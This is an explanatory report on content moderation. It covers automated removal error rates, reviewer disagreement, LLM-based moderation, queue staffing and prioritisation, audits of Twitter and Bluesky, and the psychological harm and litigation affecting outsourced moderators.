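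When the pandemic began in 2020, YouTube sent many reviewers home and let software remove more videos without a human check. The company removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from about 6 million in the previous quarter. It later said it had knowingly accepted lower accuracy so that fewer harmful videos would stay up. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, but creators appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, so this figure doesn't show how many of all the removals were mistakes.

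YouTube removed 11.4 million videos and fewer than 3% of the removals were appealed, so there were at most about 340,000 appeals and 170,000 restored videos, or 1.5% of those removed. The true error rate was at least the share that YouTube rightly restored, and it could have been far higher, because nobody knows how many of the removals that weren't appealed were mistakes. The change in the reversal rate between the two quarters is more useful. The platform and the appeals process were largely the same, so a doubling within three months is a strong sign that removals had become less accurate, even if there was some change in who appealed.

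YouTube brought back more human review later in 2020. Its software then was much older than the LLMs Meta now uses, so we can't use the episode to predict how Meta's change will turn out. Across the industry, automation lasted longer than the emergency. EFF (2026), a digital rights organization, says it urged platforms in 2020 to make their new automated processes temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. It now describes automation as a permanent feature of moderation and says many of the safeguards are still missing.

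Davies (2026) reported for Euronews that Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It also accepts disputes about posts that a platform left up, so its cases can reveal missed violations that the poster would never appeal.

Counts by campaign groups also need careful interpretation. Repro Uncensored, an organization that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 cases on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 514 in the first half of 2026. Some news reports compare the 210 with 657, but Infobae explains that 657 is the 2026 figure for every platform the group monitors, in 44 countries. The rise on Meta's platforms could partly reflect better-known reporting channels or more active volunteers. The counts cover only incidents the group managed to document, and they don't establish that each removal was wrong or that AI caused it. Without a count of all removals,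 they also can't be used to calculate a rate.

The group's records include 296 cases in which the user reported appealing. Only 98 of these have a documented reply, and it is unclear whether a person wrote any of them. Unanswered appeals don't add to a platform's published reversal rate, so the rate can look stable while users are waiting.

### When reviewers disagree

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and on a difficult post it may be hard to tell which reviewer is wrong. In May 2023, during a political crisis in Pakistan, a politician told parliament that public officials, including himself, should be sacrificed and hanged. A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook, where users shared it about 20,000 times. *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) reports that Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times as a possible breach of the rule against incitement. One reviewer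 decided that it broke the rule and another that it didn't. Policy and subject experts then concluded that it was allowed, and the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, agreed.

The 45 flags are closer to one piece of evidence against the video than to 45, because systems trained on similar examples will keep reacting to the same violent words. The human reviewers did reach separate judgments, but if only one of them had reviewed a user's post, the outcome would have depended on which reviewer it was. Knowledge of Pakistani politics and enough time to apply it settled the case.

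Disagreement gives a rough way to estimate human error without an answer key. If two reviewers judge the same posts separately and each is wrong with probability p, they disagree with probability:

d = 2p(1 − p)

Two reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time will disagree on 18% of posts if their mistakes are independent. On another 1%, both will be wrong and agree, so comparing their decisions won't reveal the error. Assuming independence is optimistic, since both may take a sarcastic post literally. They will then agree, and an error rate estimated from how often they disagree will be too low. The same problem arises when a platform checks an LLM against reviewers. Meta trained its LLMs partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online, so the models could have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes and then scored well for repeating them.

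People and LLMs seem to struggle with the same kinds of post. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, showed pairs of artificial social media posts to 1,854 people and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy based on that of X (formerly Twitter). The posts varied in the slur they used, the topic, the author's apparent race and gender, and how other users had responded. Davidson gave the same pairs to six reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and measured how long those steps were.

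When both posts contained the same slur, so that it could not be used to choose between them, people took about 31% longer to decide and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. Across types of offensive language, people's average decision time correlated closely with the models' average reasoning length (0.85 to 0.93). For single decisions the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19, so reasoning length accounts for roughly 2% to 4% of the variation in how long people took. A platform could use reasoning length to find categories of post that need more human attention, but it would be a poor guide to which individual posts a reviewer will find hard.

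The experiment does not measure error, because the pairs have no correct answer. Participants also compared two posts, while a moderator usually decides whether one post stays up. Still, the experiment suggests that if LLMs replaced reviewers, largely the same cases would remain difficult, namely posts that cannot be judged by their wording alone. A test set made up mostly of obvious violations would contain few such posts.

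### Satire, quoted abuse and reclaimed slurs

Many wrongful removals happen because the same words or picture can break a rule in one post and be harmless in another, depending on who is speaking and why. A satirist exaggerates a view to mock it, and someone reporting abuse may repeat it word for word. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, people often complain that Meta's automated systems, and sometimes its reviewers, have mistaken posts condemning hate speech for hate speech and taken them down.

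Automated moderation can multiply a human reviewer's mistake. A Meta reviewer wrongly added a political cartoon from Colombia, which criticized police violence, to a bank of banned images. Software then removed matching copies wherever users posted them. According to the Oversight Board's 2022 decision, 215 people appealed and 98% of them won. Yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case, so the successful appeals did not help anyone else who posted it.

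Older classifiers can also overlook plainly visible context. In another of the Oversight Board's cases, a classifier trained to find nudity removed an Instagram picture showing the symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's rules allow nudity for medical education, and the words "Breast Cancer" were at the top of the image in Portuguese. Meta improved how its systems detect such signals. In 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send reviewers 2,500 posts that software would previously have removed. Most people would probably have judged the original picture correctly at a glance, so this error was much easier to prevent than the one in the Pakistani case.

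Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge because members of a group may use an insult among themselves, as a joke or a sign of belonging, in text identical to an attack. Telling the two apart requires knowing something about the author and the audience, which a platform often can't or shouldn't infer. Models can also learn bias from human labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when African Americans wrote them. People who were prompted to consider the writer's dialect were less likely to label such tweets offensive. So some of the bias came from labellers who lacked context, and better software trained on the same labels would reproduce it.

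Missing context causes false negatives too. The Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a Polish post that showed a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that hang themselves. The post incited suicide, and the user who wrote it had described themselves as transphobic in their profile. No single word in the post would have triggered a filter. People who want to evade moderation choose such wording, so a model's recall on last year's violations may overstate the share of violations it will catch this year.

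LLMs should do better than older classifiers on many of these posts because they can take in a caption, a picture and a written exception together. But a model that is given a rule may not follow it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's developer may have set other instructions that take priority over a platform's rule. Users can also hide text in a post to mislead the model. The paper concludes that LLMs should only assist human decisions. It is a position paper without an experiment of its own, and its technical points support careful testing of every new instruction more strongly than they support limiting LLMs to an assisting role.

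A wrongful removal can lead to further penalties because platforms count violations against an account. The Oversight Board warns that fast automated decisions can add up until the account is disabled. Someone who regularly documents abuse could lose their account because the same mistake is made several times. In June 2026, according to Infobae, the Board recommended that Meta explain these decisions more clearly and have people review the difficult appeals.

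### Languages with less data and fewer reviewers

In many languages, models have less text to learn from, and platforms employ fewer people who could notice the models' mistakes. Developers of multilingual models hope that what a model learns in English will carry over to these languages. But an insult can stop reading as an insult when it is translated literally, and the Oversight Board doubts how well a model trained mainly on machine-translated English can follow cultural references or humour in Amharic, which tens of millions of people speak in Ethiopia.

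Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. For many users, the realistic alternative to an LLM is therefore no review in their language, so even a mediocre model could be an improvement. But coverage only means that the system will produce a decision. Meta would have to publish error rates by language to show that the decisions are good, but its precision figures are global averages.

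Even a wealthy country with a small language gets few moderators. Denmark's Ministry of Higher Education and Science (Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet) counted Danish-speaking moderators on eight social media platforms in the second half of 2025. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had none, YouTube had 24, and Facebook and Instagram shared 25. By the calculation in the previous section, estimating precision to within one percentage point takes about 3,460 labelled posts, or roughly 140 for each of Meta's 25 moderators. Meta could therefore measure and publish its error rate in Danish, but LinkedIn, X and Pinterest would first have to hire a Danish speaker.

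## Choosing which posts people review, and how many reviewers that takes

Twenty-five moderators can't read everything people post in Danish, and no large platform has enough staff to read everything posted in English. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) puts Facebook's workforce in spring 2023 at about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million per reviewer. Platforms therefore let a classifier decide which posts a moderator reviews.

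The usual rule is the pair of thresholds described earlier, which sends reviewers the posts with middling scores. Review is most useful for these posts because the software is most likely to get them wrong. If a post has a 50% chance of breaking a rule, removing it and leaving it up are equally likely to be mistakes, but at 99% a reviewer will rarely change the result.

Reviewers can still end up with the wrong posts if posts are chosen by score alone. Lykouris and Weng point out that mistakes on posts with similar scores can do very different amounts of harm. Posts containing one phrase might nearly all be mildly rude, while posts containing another are mostly harmless but include a few serious threats. Posts with the second phrase may deserve more review, even if their average score is further from the borderline.

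### What each choice costs

Take the classifier from the base-rate example, which flags 12,670 of a million posts a day, and suppose that a reviewer makes 400 decisions a day. If one person reads each flagged post, the platform needs:

12,670 ÷ 400 = 31.7, so 32 reviewers

If three people read each post, they make 38,010 decisions a day and the platform needs 96 reviewers at work each day. The queue runs all year and an employee works perhaps 230 days, so the platform would need to employ about 153 people, or about 51 if only one person reads each post.

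Additional reviewers improve decisions. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, single reviewers make 1,267 wrong decisions a day. A majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, or 355 times a day, provided their mistakes are independent. The platform can get the same decisions with 70 reviewers instead of 96 by calling in the third reviewer only when the first two disagree. That happens on 18% of posts, so each post needs 2.18 reviews on average.

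Automatic removal also reduces the number of reviewers needed. With two thresholds, software removes 3,097 of the flagged posts by itself, and the remaining 9,573 need 24 reviewers. That is eight fewer reviewers a day, but the software removes 997 harmless posts that nobody has reviewed.

A platform also has to choose between one threshold for everything and separate ones for each kind of violation and each language. Separate thresholds make sense because some mistakes do more harm than others (missing a death threat is worse than missing an insult) and because the same score can mean different things in Turkish and in French. But the platform needs labelled posts to set each threshold, and the total can be large, as the earlier estimate of 2.1 million labels shows. A reasonable compromise is to set separate thresholds for the most severe violations and for the languages where the classifier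 performs worst.

Then there is the question of whether a post stays visible while it waits. If it does, 2,700 violations a day circulate until a reviewer reaches them. If it doesn't, 9,970 harmless posts vanish until a reviewer restores them. Let p be the chance that a flagged post breaks the rules. Hiding posts first does less harm when:

p × (harm per hour of showing a violation) > (1 − p) × (harm per hour of hiding a harmless post)

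At the example's precision of 21%, an hour of showing a violation would have to be about 3.7 times as harmful as an hour of hiding a harmless post. A credible threat may well be that harmful, but a rude joke probably isn't. Platforms can also restrict a post or account without removing it. Bluesky (2026), a social network with about 41 million users, reports that in 2025 its software put a temporary "needs-review" label on about 370,000 accounts suspected of spam and similar abuse, to give moderators time to check them.

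### Which post comes first

Reviewers rarely clear a queue at once, so its order matters. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three rankings in use. The first puts the posts most likely to break a rule at the top. The second multiplies that likelihood by the post's recent views, and the third by a model's prediction of its future views. *QUEST* (2021) mentions a Facebook system for forecasting popularity that could supply such predictions.

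Gocmen and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, argue that all three rankings waste some reviewing time. In their example, restated here in hours and views, a reviewer can handle one post an hour. Every hour brings one text post and one video, and all posts are equally likely to break the rules. The text post will get 2 views an hour for five hours. The video gets 3 views in its first hour and then, with equal odds, either no more or 6 an hour for four hours. The video has more views now and more expected views (15 against 10), so both view-based rankings put it first. The reviewer then never reaches a text post, and the platform lets through 10 views for each hour's posts. If she instead waits an hour to see which videos keep getting views, every video gets 3 views before she decides, but she can skip half of them and review new text posts in that time, which lowers the total to 8.

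The ranking they propose applies this idea by capping predicted future views, so that a small chance of enormous popularity doesn't push a post to the top too early. In simulations, it prevented as many views of violating posts as existing rankings did, with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. In the staffing example, that would save about four to six of the 32 reviewers. The simulations combined real viewing histories of YouTube videos with invented probabilities of a violation, so a platform would have to repeat the test on its own posts.

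Views are also an incomplete measure of harm. A post with a 30% chance of breaking a rule and 10,000 expected views scores 3,000. A threat against a schoolgirl scores only 45 if it is 90% likely to break a rule and 50 classmates will see it. The threat comes first only if the platform counts each view of it as at least 67 times as harmful as a view of the other post. Someone has to choose these weights, and the choice probably affects who gets help more than any improvement to the forecast would.

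Platforms can also reduce reviewers' work. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes grouping near-identical posts so that one decision covers them all, and finding the suspicious part of a video so that the reviewer doesn't have to watch the rest. But when posts are grouped, a wrong decision applies to all of them, as happened with the Colombian cartoon.

### An audit of Twitter

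Few outsiders can check how well a platform routes posts to reviewers. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, could do so for Twitter (now X) because they had a record of all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one day in September 2022, about a month before Elon Musk bought the company. They sampled 540,000 tweets across eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. Three native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's own hate speech policy. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 original tweets a day.

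Five months later the researchers looked for the tweets again. Their random sample of 240,000 tweets in the eight languages contained 706 hateful ones, and 80% of these were still online. Twitter probably removed less than the missing 20%, since the data don't distinguish tweets that Twitter deleted from tweets that users deleted themselves. Account suspensions, which are certainly Twitter's decisions, explain only 8.6%. Twitter may also have removed other hateful tweets before they could be counted, because the record captured each tweet about ten minutes after posting. The researchers searched the full record for nine explicit phrases, such as calls to kill all Jews, and found five genuine cases, so Twitter did not remove all such tweets within those ten minutes.

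Twitter acted far more often against other content than against hateful tweets. After five months, 56% of scam tweets and 50% of adult tweets were gone. Once the researchers allowed for differences between accounts and languages, hateful tweets were barely more likely to disappear than ordinary ones. Tweets that called for violence did not disappear more often than other hateful tweets, although there were only 60 of them, too few to reveal a moderate difference. Twitter also did not remove hateful tweets more often when they drew more engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes). If Twitter had ranked its review queue by harm and reach, it should have removed violent and high-engagement hateful tweets more often than other hateful tweets.

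Tonneau and colleagues tested widely used classifiers without human review and found no threshold in any language that gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, an LLM from OpenAI, caught most hateful tweets but wrongly flagged a great many others. The classifiers' most common mistake was giving high scores to insults that didn't target a protected group, such as a religion or nationality. These insults made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores.

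The GPT-5.1 result is weaker evidence about LLMs in general. The researchers instructed the model to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the human labellers looked for direct attacks and incitement. Some of its false positives may therefore come from the instruction. It also classified each tweet without the surrounding conversation.

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Based on average figures, roughly 4.5% of the tweets in that band were hateful, compared with 0.29% overall. A platform that deleted the whole band would be wrong about 95% of the time, but a reviewer reading it would find hate about 16 times as often as in a random sample. A classifier that is too inaccurate to delete tweets automatically can therefore still be useful for choosing which ones people review.

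### What more reviewers could have prevented

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a review queue. They ranked tweets by a combination of hate score and early engagement, and had moderators work down from the top:

tweets reviewed per day = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ readers per tweet

The researchers assumed that each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators read each tweet, which works out to about 267 reviewed tweets per moderator per day. They used the moderator numbers X reported for August to October 2023 and assumed that 31% of moderators worked on hate speech, because hate speech made up that share of manual decisions in 2024. With this workforce, review prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate, measured by engagement with hateful tweets.

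The average doesn't show the large differences between languages. In the table, average precision measures how well the best classifier ranks hateful tweets above others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about equal to the share of tweets that are hateful.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Average precision | Exposure prevented by reported staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.31 | Meaningful |
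| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.02 | Staffing not reported |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.28 | Near zero |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.08 | Near zero |
| German | 0.25% | 0.12 | Meaningful |
| English | 0.19% | 0.11 | Meaningful |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.08 | Staffing not reported |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.21 | Near zero |

Classifiers ranked Spanish tweets better than German ones, yet Spanish tweets went almost unmoderated in the simulation. There were nearly ten times as many of them as German tweets, and X had not hired proportionally more moderators to review them. A better classifier would do little for moderation in Spanish without more reviewers, while moderation in Arabic needs both a better classifier and more reviewers.

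Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 1.7%. That is about $66 million a year, enough for roughly 1,100 moderator positions at $20 an hour. Doing the same in German would cost about $21 million. Covering all eight languages would cost 7.9% of revenue and require 21,665 positions. Finding 80% of the hateful tweets in English, rather than preventing 80% of the exposure, would cost 8.2% of revenue. The difference is large because engagement is concentrated in a few tweets. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% got 80% of it.

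The researchers conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend money, not because of technical limits. Their figures support that fairly well for English and German. The argument is weaker across all eight languages, since 7.9% of revenue is a lot to spend on one type of violation and much of it pays for reviewers to make up for poor detection in Arabic and Turkish.

Some of the simulation's assumptions raise the estimated cost of review. With one reader per tweet, the English figure falls to 0.4% of revenue. But the simulation also assumes that reviewers correctly remove every hateful tweet they read, so it can't show how many more mistakes a single reader would make. The costs include wages but not training, management or infrastructure. The estimate of prevented exposure is also optimistic. It counts the engagement used to rank a tweet as prevented, even though that engagement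 happened before a reviewer opened the tweet. The simulation uses it as a stand-in for the engagement that would have followed.

The audit also covers only text from a single day four years ago. X has since changed owners and cut staff, so the removal rates apply to Twitter before those changes. The 2023 staffing figures probably understate how many moderators worked there in 2022. Other platforms can reuse the method with their own volumes, wages and scores.

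### Inferring human review from delays on Bluesky

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a person or software made a moderation decision. Bluesky publishes a record of its decisions, most of them labels that hide a post, put a warning on it or mark what it contains. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, analysed 10.6 million of these labels from 2025. They measured the time between each post and its label. They reasoned that labels applied in large numbers within seconds came from software, and that delays of hours or days suggested human review.

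The median delay was about ten seconds or less for pornography, nudity, self-harm and graphic images, but 8.4 days for rude posts, 10.8 days for threats and 13 days for intolerance. This largely matches Bluesky's own figures. The company says people applied all of the labels for rudeness, threats and intolerance, but only 1% of those for pornography and 8% of those for self-harm.

Delay is an indirect measure of human oversight because it combines the time a post spent in a queue with the time someone spent reading it. An 8.4-day delay could include ten seconds of reading. Software can also act late. Half of Bluesky's takedowns came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after posting, and many were duplicates. One bulk removal could produce this pattern, though Singh and colleagues read the delay as a sign of human oversight. For a label on sexual drawings and animation, the median delay was 10.8 days,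 even though Bluesky reported that people applied 0% of these labels. An earlier company report said Bluesky mostly used this label after artists appealed against an automatic one, which may explain the delay.

The researchers also checked 1,000 labelled posts themselves and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. Agreement was 90.3% for the mostly automated labels and 75.5% for those with more human involvement. For rudeness, it was only 50.9%. Bluesky's moderators get the harder posts, and the researchers read replies without the conversation around them, so the lower rate doesn't show that the moderators are worse than the software.

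In a random sample of 1,000 other posts, the researchers found 27 harmful ones. Bluesky had labelled six of them, a recall of 22%, though with so few posts the true figure could plausibly be from about 11% to 41%. All six had automated labels. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 harmful posts that would have needed a person's judgment, probably because moderators mostly see what users report.

The researchers searched for unlabelled pictures that resembled labelled ones and found 36 that Bluesky should have caught. They ran these through the rules Bluesky published in 2024, which may have changed since, and found that 22 had received a relevant score, but it was below the threshold. Sending posts that score just below a threshold to reviewers could catch pictures like these, but it would make the review queue longer.

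### When there are too few reviewers

A backlog can form even without any cuts. The 32 reviewers in the staffing example can make 12,800 decisions a day, only 130 more than they need. If a riot or an election brings 20% more flagged posts for one day, 2,404 posts are left unreviewed at the end of it, and the team needs another 19 days to catch up. A team of 36 would catch up the next day, though the four extra reviewers would seem unnecessary in a plan based on ordinary days.

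If a platform cuts staff, as Meta has, it can let posts wait or make the remaining reviewers work faster. The table shows the effects of both options for 12,670 posts a day and an eight-hour shift without breaks. The waiting times are for reviewers who take the oldest post first.

| Reviewers | Posts left over each day | Wait for a new post after 30 days | Time per post if nothing may wait |
|---|---|---|---|
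| 32 | 0 | Same day | 73 seconds |
| 28 | 1,470 | 3.9 days | 64 seconds |
| 24 | 3,070 | 9.6 days | 55 seconds |
| 16 | 6,270 | 29 days | 36 seconds |

With a quarter fewer reviewers, the wait reaches nearly ten days after a month and keeps growing. By then, most people who were going to see a post have seen it. Long queues can also create more work if people report the same posts repeatedly while they wait. Bluesky says this may have happened in early 2025, when it had large backlogs after an influx of users around the US election.

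Faster reviewing avoids the backlog but leaves less time to open the thread, translate a phrase or look up a name. At 36 seconds per post, a reviewer makes about 790 decisions a day. Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Paul Barrett that put platform moderators at 600 to 800 items a day. Thirty-six seconds is probably enough for an obvious scam, but a reviewer could not have settled the case of the speech in the Pakistani parliament in that time. Managers who track only decisions per day will see the shorter review time as a gain in productivity.

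Ranking the queue means reviewers see the most urgent posts first, but some posts never reach a reviewer. With 16 reviewers, nearly half of each day's flagged posts would go unread, yet the average wait for the posts that were read could still be very short. A platform should also track how many flagged posts nobody reviewed.

Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to reviewers only if the expected harm of leaving the decision to software exceeds the harm of delaying other posts. Their method estimates the harm of delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so it sends more posts to reviewers when the queue is short and fewer when reviewers are scarce. In their simulations, this worked better than rules that ignored the queue.

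Leaving posts unreviewed also causes a slower problem, because reviewers' decisions become training data for the classifier. If nobody reads a certain kind of post, the classifier gets no corrections on it and can go on making the same mistake. Lykouris and Weng keep a priority queue for posts whose labels would improve the classifier most, limited to one post at a time so that it doesn't crowd out the rest. A platform that cuts its reviewers to the minimum will be tempted to drop such posts first, since reading them doesn't help clear the current backlog.

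## Harm to content moderators and ways to reduce it

Reviewing a beheading affects a moderator very differently from reviewing a spam link, although a staffing calculation counts each as one decision. Many former moderators say the work did them lasting psychological damage. To prevent this, employers need to know how much of the harm comes from the posts and how much from the pace, pay and secrecy of the job, because the remedies differ.

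### Quotas, pay and secrecy

Many moderators work for outsourcing firms rather than for the platforms whose posts they review. *The People Behind the Screens*, a report by UNI Global Union, an international federation of service unions, names Accenture, Concentrix, Telus Digital and Teleperformance among the firms that do this work for companies such as Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's parent. The jobs are concentrated in countries with lower wages.

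Moderators in a University of Queensland study (2025) routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 19 seconds each. The researcher watched some of them work over a shared screen and saw them choose items they could judge quickly and leave the complex ones pending. A quota can therefore defeat the purpose of ranking the queue, because it rewards moderators for avoiding the posts that most need human review.

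The labour rights organization Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers for its report *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), which covers Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. According to Altiorem's summary, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, 42 of them worked for Meta's contractors, 24 for ByteDance's and 17 for OpenAI's. Workers in Colombia and Kenya reported having 7 to 12 seconds per case and reviewing 700 to 1,000 cases a shift. Even 1,000 cases in eight hours would leave 29 seconds for each, so the shorter times may describe the fastest queues. Bonuses made up as much as 70% of some workers' pay, so a missed target could cost them most of their income. Equidem wants to cap bonuses at 25%.

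Equidem's interviews show that such conditions exist at several contractors, but not how common they are. The sample was not random, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk to a campaigning organization. OpenAI told Equidem that it had investigated the claims and found no evidence for them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025).

Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) make claims about harm to moderators hard to check. In World Commerce Review's *The 21st century hazardous job*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli calls moderators' contracts "NDAs disguised as work contracts" and says they don't mention the specific health risks. According to Altiorem's summary, these agreements have kept some workers from seeking care.

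Pay is also in dispute. Sama, the contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi from 2019 to 2023, says it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). TIME reported in 2022 that some of these moderators took home as little as $1.50 an hour. Both could be true, because Kenya's minimum wage is very low. Fairwork, a research project that rates employers of digital workers, gave Sama 3 points out of 10, according to PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya*.

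### Diagnoses and surveys

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a condition in which people relive a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on alert. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, doesn't count events seen only on a screen as traumatic unless viewing them is part of someone's job. A moderator can therefore meet the definition of PTSD after watching a video that would not count for an ordinary user.

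Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 of the roughly 185 former moderators suing Meta and its contractors in Kenya. He diagnosed PTSD in all 144 and rated the symptoms severe or extremely severe in 81% of them, the Guardian reported in December 2024. Most had left the job at least a year earlier.

Everyone he assessed had volunteered and was claiming compensation, so the 100% rate can't be applied to moderators in general. It still implies a high minimum for this workplace. About 260 moderators worked at the Nairobi hub when Sama announced its closure. If the diagnoses are right and nobody else at the hub had PTSD, the rate would be:

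144 ÷ 260 = 55%

By comparison, Koenen and colleagues (2017), in *Posttraumatic stress disorder in the World Mental Health Surveys*, estimated that 3.9% of people across 24 countries had PTSD at some point in their lives. But the general population is a poor comparison group for young migrants in insecure jobs, some of whom may have experienced violence before they joined Sama. Even if every diagnosis is correct, the assessments can't separate the effects of the posts from those of earlier trauma, low pay or sudden dismissal.

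Surveys avoid the problem with evidence from litigation but have other weaknesses. For *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), Spence, Bifulco and colleagues surveyed 213 moderators about distress, well-being and secondary trauma (trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering). More than a quarter reported moderate to severe distress. The more often moderators saw distressing material, the more distress and secondary trauma they reported, though the link was weaker among those with supportive colleagues.

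We'd expect a link between exposure and symptoms if the posts cause harm, but the survey took place only once and had no comparison group of other workers. Distressed moderators may remember more of what they saw as disturbing. Those who suffered most may already have quit, which would make the survey's figures too low. A questionnaire measures symptoms but can't replace a clinician's diagnosis.

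A better study would follow new moderators from their first day and compare them with call-centre staff at the same contractor, who have similar pay, shifts and supervision but don't see the images that moderators review. Contractors could run such a study fairly easily, but the findings might be used against them in court.

### The American settlement and the Kenyan cases

In 2018 Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook posts for a contractor in California, sued Facebook, saying the work had given her PTSD. In May 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million to 11,250 current and former moderators in four states, an average of about $4,600 each before lawyers' fees, without admitting wrongdoing. Every moderator was due at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could receive up to $50,000. Facebook also agreed to mute videos and show them in black and white by default, and to have its contractors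 provide weekly sessions with a licensed counsellor. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the work had caused the illnesses.

The Kenyan litigation began in May 2022, when Daniel Motaung, a South African former moderator, sued Sama and Meta. He alleged forced labour, human trafficking and union busting, and Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to openDemocracy's *Facebook lawsuit in Kenya could affect Big Tech accountability across Africa*. Another 43 moderators sued in March 2023, and their group later grew to about 185. They say Sama dismissed them unlawfully and that they were then shut out of jobs at Majorel, the contractor that took over the work. Associated Press puts their claim at $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million per person.

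Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, because it neither operated in the country nor employed the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument on 20 September 2024 and ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya. It also overturned an order to keep paying the moderators until the case ended, as TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reported. The court did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

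In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to appear for cross-examination on a statement filed for the company. The hearing was still to come, although allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* makes the order sound like a victory. The case was back before the court on 19 October 2026, and the claims had still not been established, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*. Another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

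Kenya may change who is legally responsible for outsourced workers. In December 2024 President William Ruto told Sama that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) points out that the bill he was referring to had not yet passed. The National Assembly passed it on 19 August 2026, but as of late September the president had not signed it. Its supporters say it modernizes the definition of an employee. Kimani Ichung'wah, the Assembly's majority leader, told lawmakers that it would fully recognize remote and outsourced workers, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* (2026).

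Critics object that the bill makes only the outsourcing firm responsible. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) concludes that it does not help Sama but in effect frees Meta and other clients from liability. Moderators could then have a clearer claim against the contractor but none against the company whose posts they reviewed. It is unclear how the bill would affect cases already in court. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights group, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and stricter regulation of outsourcing.

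A win in one country may not improve conditions elsewhere. After the Kenyan lawsuits began, Meta moved its African moderation to Ghana, where conditions were even worse, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). In Spain, a Barcelona court recognized one moderator's trauma as a work-related injury in January 2024, without requiring a mass claim.

Unions are trying to set standards through bargaining and campaigns. UNI Global Union's *Tech Workers Rising* lists eight protocols for safer moderation, including the use of blurring and greyscale, and strict limits on time spent with harmful content. Companies are not obliged to meet these demands.

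### Blurring, breaks and counselling

The most direct way to protect moderators is to make the material less vivid. In a 2019 trial on a live review queue at Google, Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishan showed reviewers images in greyscale or blurred. Greyscale improved reviewers' mood without worsening their decisions, but full blurring made the work harder. According to *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), later designs that let reviewers unblur part of an image reduced distress further. For video, greyscale and blurring left accuracy about the same, and viewers found that a cartoon effect helped with negative emotions.

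These results support greyscale as a default that reviewers can switch off when colour matters, for example to tell blood from mud. But the trials measured mood over short periods, and none of them shows that greyscale prevents PTSD.

Muting the sound plausibly helps moderators, because screams are hard to ignore and many violations are visible without sound. The evidence for this seems to come more from practitioners' experience than from controlled trials. Moderators still need sound to judge threats, hateful songs and most speech, so muting works better as a default that they can change than as a fixed setting.

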